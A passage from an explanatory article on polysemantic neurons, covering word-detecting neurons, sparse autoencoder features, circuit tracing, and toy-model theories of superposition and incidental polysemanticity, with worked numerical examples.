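Removing neurons selective for the second sense clearly damaged that sense and left the other almost unchanged. The result for the first sense is weaker, because removing random neurons changed perplexity more, though in the opposite direction. In another test, removing sense-selective neurons changed the models' predictions three to five times as much as removing the other groups, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in the models with 12 and 13 billion parameters.

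Removing sense-blind neurons had very little effect on either sense. This is consistent with the idea that they don't store two meanings, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to recognise the word. To show that, removing them would have to do more harm than removing random neurons in a task that depends on the word itself, such as spelling it or finding a rhyme. A classifier identified the word correctly from a group's activations about 85% of the time, whichever group of neurons it used, so the sense-blind neurons carry no more information about the word than others do.

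Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate a neuron's meanings, but the resulting features may also combine two senses of a word such as "bank". Among the features that were active for an ambiguous word, between 18% and 36% responded about equally to both senses, depending on the layer and the model. An autoencoder with four times as many features did no better, with 22% to 33% of its active features responding this way, compared with 18% to 32% for the smaller one.

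Not all of these features detect a word. Feature 5132 of one GPT-2 autoencoder was sense-blind for 232 of the ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes the form of words, but these words have no form in common, and the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that fires this broadly will naturally fail to distinguish two senses of a word, so "sense-blind" covers both word detectors and unspecific features.

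Ait Hou and Hwa tested only ambiguous words, so their experiment explains only part of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. When a neuron that standard measures had flagged as polysemantic fired on two of their inputs, both inputs contained the same word about 57% of the time. That figure does not apply to a neuron that responds to Korean text and academic citations, which have no word in common.

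They also devised a correction that lowers the polysemanticity scores of word-detector neurons. It reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer and 10.4% on average over all layers, so about nine in ten were still classified as polysemantic. The true share of wrongly flagged neurons could be higher because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The correction also needs sense labels, which most texts lack.

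A different correction removes a few directions from the activations. For each of 62 words, the researchers subtracted the average activations for a synonym from those for the word, then found the directions in which these differences were largest. Removing 20 of these directions reduced the gap between W and S by about 60% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B, and removing 50 reversed it. This shows that the effect of the word is concentrated in a small part of the activations, although the researchers chose the directions to separate words from their synonyms, so some reduction was almost guaranteed.

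### Tracing behaviour through mixed neurons

Researchers can identify a neuron's role in one task without knowing everything else it does, so polysemantic neurons don't make it impossible to trace a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues, for example, found their 100 or so verb-agreement neurons without knowing what else the neurons respond to.

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the same piece of grammar but avoided interpreting neurons, because they think this generally gives confusing results. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and looked for features that make the model write "are" rather than "is" after "the men in the park". They found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing plural verbs. When they removed the plural features from the subject, the model chose singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that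 the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. The results were similar for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Both approaches can therefore trace this behaviour. The autoencoder's features have readable names, so the steps from noun to subject to verb form an explanation, while a list of 100 neurons mainly shows where to intervene. But a readable name doesn't show that a feature affects the behaviour. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb, so Solinsky and Pakhomov still had to change each feature and observe the result, as they would have with neurons.

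*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) builds a separate circuit in an image model for each concept in a given image by repeatedly linking neurons that depend on each other and have similar meanings. In principle, this suits polysemantic neurons, since a neuron that responds to cats and cars could belong to both a cat circuit and a car circuit.

Polysemantic units are more of a problem when someone wants to change one behaviour without affecting others. Bağcı and colleagues tried to make a model that describes photographs stop mentioning one object, such as a cake, but still mention everything else. Switching off subunits removed the object from 54% of the descriptions and kept 67% of the other objects. The closest result with the original units removed it from 55% but kept only 41% of the other objects. Because the removal rates were about equal, the difference in how many other objects were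 kept is a fair measure of the side effects that splitting the units avoided.

Ait Hou and Hwa found a much smaller gain when they edited GPT-2's predictions for one sense of a word and checked whether its predictions for the other sense changed too. Editing only the sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The increase was statistically significant, but its small size suggests that neurons which respond to both senses caused little of the unwanted change to the other sense.

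## Why neurons become polysemantic: toy models and theory

The best-known explanation for why training produces neurons that fire on unrelated things, such as cats and cars, is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls this an application of the pigeonhole principle. However, Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence of superposition, because they can have other causes. Finding interpretable directions with sparse autoencoders doesn't establish superposition either, since such methods can also succeed in a layer without it.

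### A car feature on dog neurons

The car neuron that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 is in layer mixed4c and fires when an image patch has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Unit 55, the cat-and-car neuron, is in the layer after that, mixed4e.

An invented example shows how this can save a neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons, one for each of four dog breeds. A dog of breed A gives the activations 1, 0, 0, 0, and a car gives 0.5 in all four neurons. In the next layer, a car neuron halves the sum of the four activations and subtracts 0.5, while a breed A neuron subtracts 0.5 from the activation of the breed A neuron below. Both then apply a ReLU.

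| Picture | Activations of the four neurons | Later car neuron | Later breed A neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Breeds A and B together | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Four neurons now represent five features, and each neuron is polysemantic. The later neurons still separate cars from dogs as long as only one feature is present. But two breeds in one picture activate the later car neuron as much as a car does, as the last row shows.

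Olah and colleagues named this phenomenon superposition and argued that it is in some sense deliberate. The network already had a neuron for cars alone, which is good evidence that it didn't mix cars with dogs because it couldn't tell them apart. They also suggested that mixing frees neurons for more important tasks, but this is harder to check because nobody knows how many features the layer represents.

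### Why rare features can share space

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial data with features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to reconstruct x:

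h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

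An example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the role of sparsity with two features and one dimension. Features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case h is 0, both outputs are 0, and the squared error is 2. Both are present with probability p², so the average error is 2p². If the network instead stores only f₁ and always outputs 0 for f₂, the average error is p. With p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 when the features share the dimension and 0.1 when only f₁ is stored. Outputting the average value of f₂ instead of 0 would lower the second figure only to 0.09.

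The ReLU is essential. Without it, the best possible readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues show why by writing out the loss when a single feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero. Summed over the choice of feature, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first part of the loss falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the readout of another. In a network without a ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to the loss, so storing more than m features never reduces the total loss. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can cancel the effect of a small positive overlap. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but these inputs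 become rarer as features become sparser.

### The pentagon

In a regular pentagon, the five directions are 72 degrees apart. If each has length one and the first lies along the horizontal axis, their first coordinates are as follows.

| Feature | Angle | First coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 |

A unit that reads the first coordinate and passes on only positive values fires for three features, strongly for feature 1 and weakly for features 2 and 5. If these features were unrelated, the unit would be polysemantic, and someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most would think it detected only feature 1.

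To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of h with each of the five directions. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the results are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and the network can remove the 0.31s by using a negative bias and longer direction vectors. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and each neighbour gives 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45, which is zero after rounding. But if feature 1 has a strength of 0.5, the network reconstructs it as only about 0.28. Since the features in the experiment take all values between 0 and 1, the trained networks use only a slight negative bias as a compromise.

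Elhage and colleagues also calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. For any feature in the pentagon, the sum is 1² + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so D is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five features' values add up to 2, the number of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the same quantity as a limited resource, because its total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

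### Axes that matter and axes that don't

The plain model has no unit that takes the first coordinate as input, so the pentagon doesn't yet show how polysemantic neurons form. If you rotate all five directions by 36 degrees, their first coordinates become 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31 and 0.81, and the imagined unit fires for two features instead of three. The network's outputs don't change, because they depend only on the overlaps WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. Nothing in training favours one rotation over another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the individual numbers in h are polysemantic.

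Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only where something in the network makes the axes special, and they call such axes a privileged basis. An activation function makes the axes special because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), discarding the −1. If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged.

Their second model therefore also applies a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). It has ten features and five neurons. The table shows what the best networks did as the features became rarer.

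| Probability that a feature is present | Features represented | Neurons with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.05–0.08 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.04 or less | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, two neurons represent three features. Two of the features use one neuron each, and the third uses both. In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each neuron helps represent four features. These are the best of 1,000 networks trained at each sparsity level, so they show which arrangement has the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues report, however, that typical networks were often similar.

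A weakness of this model is that its hidden ReLU only hinders it. When Elhage and colleagues allowed the hidden neurons to have biases, training made all the biases positive, so the neurons stayed above the threshold and the ReLU had no effect. They therefore trained a third model to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. The simplest solution uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way, but the researchers gave theirs 100.

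When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all neurons were. At the intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many of the other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so nearly all their strongest activations would come from one feature. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

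Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of this work. The Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a further solution: when both features are common and important, the hidden unit's value can be about 0.71 times their sum. The unit then responds to both features in the same way, so the network cannot separate them afterwards. Sparsity plays no part in this solution.

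### Storing features and computing with them

A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, but the theory that Shi and colleagues survey shows that the number of features a layer can hold depends on how the network reads them. If up to k features are active at once, a single linear map that recovers every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². Sparse optimization, which searches for the combination of a few features that best explains the activations, can succeed with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k. A neuron in the next layer cannot carry out such a search because it only computes one weighted sum and applies a threshold. Far more features may therefore be mathematically recoverable from a layer than the network can use.

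Computing new features requires more neurons than storing existing ones. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of logical tasks, a network that computes m′ outputs needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Computing 100 times as many outputs raises this minimum slightly more than tenfold, whereas storing 100 times as many yes-or-no features adds only a fixed number of dimensions. Superposition can still greatly reduce the number of neurons needed for computation, since the square root grows much more slowly than m′, but the bound limits how many computed features each neuron can serve.

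### Mixing by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They studied a toy model much like the plain one above, but with at least as many hidden units as features and only one feature present at a time. They also added L1 regularization to the training, a penalty that grows with the total size of the hidden activations.

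Without the penalty, the model would have no special axes. A feature of length one could have the direction (0.6, 0.8), whose entries add up to 1.4, or (0, 1), whose entries add up to 1, so the penalty is lowest when a feature uses one unit. Lecomte says the penalty was strong enough in their model to align every feature completely with a unit.

The unit a feature ends up on depends on the random weights at the start of training. If two features start closest to the same unit, training can strengthen both connections, even though other units are free. With n features and m units, any two features start closest to the same unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m), or about n²/(2m). *Incidental polysemanticity* gives the same argument. For 100 features, this means about 50 collisions with 100 units, about five with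 1,000, and one with nearly 5,000. As with shared birthdays, collisions are surprisingly common because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features.

Training should remove some of these collisions. If both features change the unit's activation in the same direction, the network can't distinguish them, and training tends to separate them. If they change it in opposite directions, the sign distinguishes them, as in the example with f₁ − f₂, and there is no error for training to correct. Both cases are equally likely at the start, so about half of the collisions should last. But a ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so it could not represent two features in this way.

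The result may also depend on the assumption that features never occur together. If they sometimes did, sharing a unit would cause errors, and long enough training might separate them. But rare features would give training little reason to do so. If two features each appear independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in only one input in 10,000, and random variation in training could easily outweigh the benefit of handling that case correctly. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the activations, not just L1 regularization, can lead to incidental polysemanticity.

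In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), weak L1 regularization left neurons more polysemantic. This is compatible with Lecomte's result, despite the apparent conflict. Lecomte expects every unit in their own model to respond to every feature without the penalty, so the penalty could remove most of this mixing and still leave the collisions. The 2022 work also produced about equally monosemantic neurons without any penalty, by starting training with negative biases, and the resulting network had a lower loss than the best one trained with the penalty. This supports the idea that the starting point, as well as the data and the number of neurons, affects how polysemantic neurons become.

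Training the same network several times from different random weights could help distinguish accidents from superposition. If features share neurons by chance, the combinations should change each time. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the arrangement depended strongly on which features occurred together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while those that always did tended to be perpendicular. This fits the placement of the car feature on the dog neurons, since photographs seldom show both cars and dogs. A recurring combination would therefore suggest superposition, but changing combinations would be weaker evidence of accident, because many arrangements may work equally well. The units of a sparse autoencoder may follow a different rule. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) predicts that they will mix features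 that often occur together.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A layer's features may not line up with its neurons, as with the two invented neurons in the first section. Suppose a cat has the direction (1, 0) and a car (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Shi and colleagues show that after a 45-degree rotation, the cat becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the car (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons depend on both features. The directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back recovers the original features, so this isn't superposition by their definition, which requires the directions to overlap. Activation functions usually discourage such rotations, but only weakly when the features are rarely present together.

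A calculation may also require a neuron to combine features. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers x and y, such as the length and width of a room. A layer of ReLU neurons can't multiply directly, but it can approximate squares with a series of straight lines, and a product is a difference of two squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For x = 3 and y = 5, this gives 64/4 − 4/4 = 16 − 1 = 15. Some of the neurons therefore track x + y. Such a neuron has the same activation for a room of 3 by 5 as for one of 1 by 7, and it fires strongly if either number is large. A researcher who varied the length and width separately would think it responded to two things, even though the layer has only two features to represent and can do so without superposition. You could also say that x + y is the feature and the neuron is monosemantic, in which case the researcher chose the wrong description.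 This kind of calculation probably doesn't explain a neuron that fires on both Korean text and academic citations, because it is hard to think of a calculation that would use their sum.

These examples all assume that a network represents features as directions, so that doubling the activations makes a feature stronger without changing what it is. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* tested this in InceptionV1. When the researchers multiplied all the activations in one layer by the same number, their direction stayed the same, but their meaning to later layers could change. For example, the network's classification of one picture changed from cougar to cheetah.

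Because neurons have thresholds, scaling up one layer's activations can change the direction of the next layer's activations. Suppose one neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a) and another ReLU(a − 3). With a = 2, their activations are 2 and 0. Doubling a to 4 makes them 4 and 1, which is a different direction. Each threshold divides the space of activations in two, and together they cut it into many regions, called polytopes. Within a region, the later layers behave like a linear function, but the function can differ between regions. A neuron could therefore contribute to different features in different regions and look polysemantic when you average over all of them.

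The experiment shows that a direction alone doesn't always determine meaning. It is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, since the scaled activations may be larger than any that real pictures produce. The researchers note that scaling often leads to a related category, as with the two big cats, and that studying directions has explained a good deal about how networks work.

A network might go further and memorise items by giving each one something like a binary number. The three units that represented eight animals in an earlier section could do this, with each unit on for four animals that have nothing in common. This is superposition if each animal counts as a feature, because three units then represent eight features. It isn't if the features are the three binary digits, since each unit then represents exactly one, although no digit means anything to a person.

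Finally, a neuron may seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept that unites its triggers. Entropy, for instance, rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so someone who had never studied physics would probably call a neuron that tracks entropy polysemantic. The word-detecting neurons in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* are a simpler case. In both cases the apparent mixture comes from the observer's description, so we don't need to explain it by how the network was trained.

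### From toy models to trained networks

Elhage and colleagues proved that superposition can occur and can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it causes the polysemantic neurons in trained networks. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In a toy model, researchers choose the features, how often each appears and how much it matters, and can read each feature's direction from the weights. In a trained network, as Shi and colleagues emphasise, researchers have to estimate the directions, and to do that they must already assume that the features are directions.

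The toy models are also much simpler than the networks they are meant to explain. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the standard analysis covers a single compressed layer whose weights also do the decoding, while a language model has many layers with separate weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reliably changed the amount of superposition in a toy model. A toy model trained with one weight decay setting therefore can't predict how much superposition a language model trained with another will have.

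Elhage and colleagues offer some indirect support from real networks for the prediction that rarer features lead to more mixing. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect more specific and therefore rarer things. In language models, the neurons of the first MLP are often extremely polysemantic. The researchers suggest that this layer may separate different uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each use would be rare. But they already knew of both observations when they built their toy models. Accidental mixing could also be more common for rare features, because training seldom corrects it.

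A better test would be to widen a layer and see when the mixing stops. If neurons are polysemantic only because features outnumber them, 100 neurons should be enough to keep 100 features separate. If chance collisions are responsible, some mixing should persist until the layer has several thousand neurons. But nobody knows how many features a trained network has, and a wider network might learn more of them.
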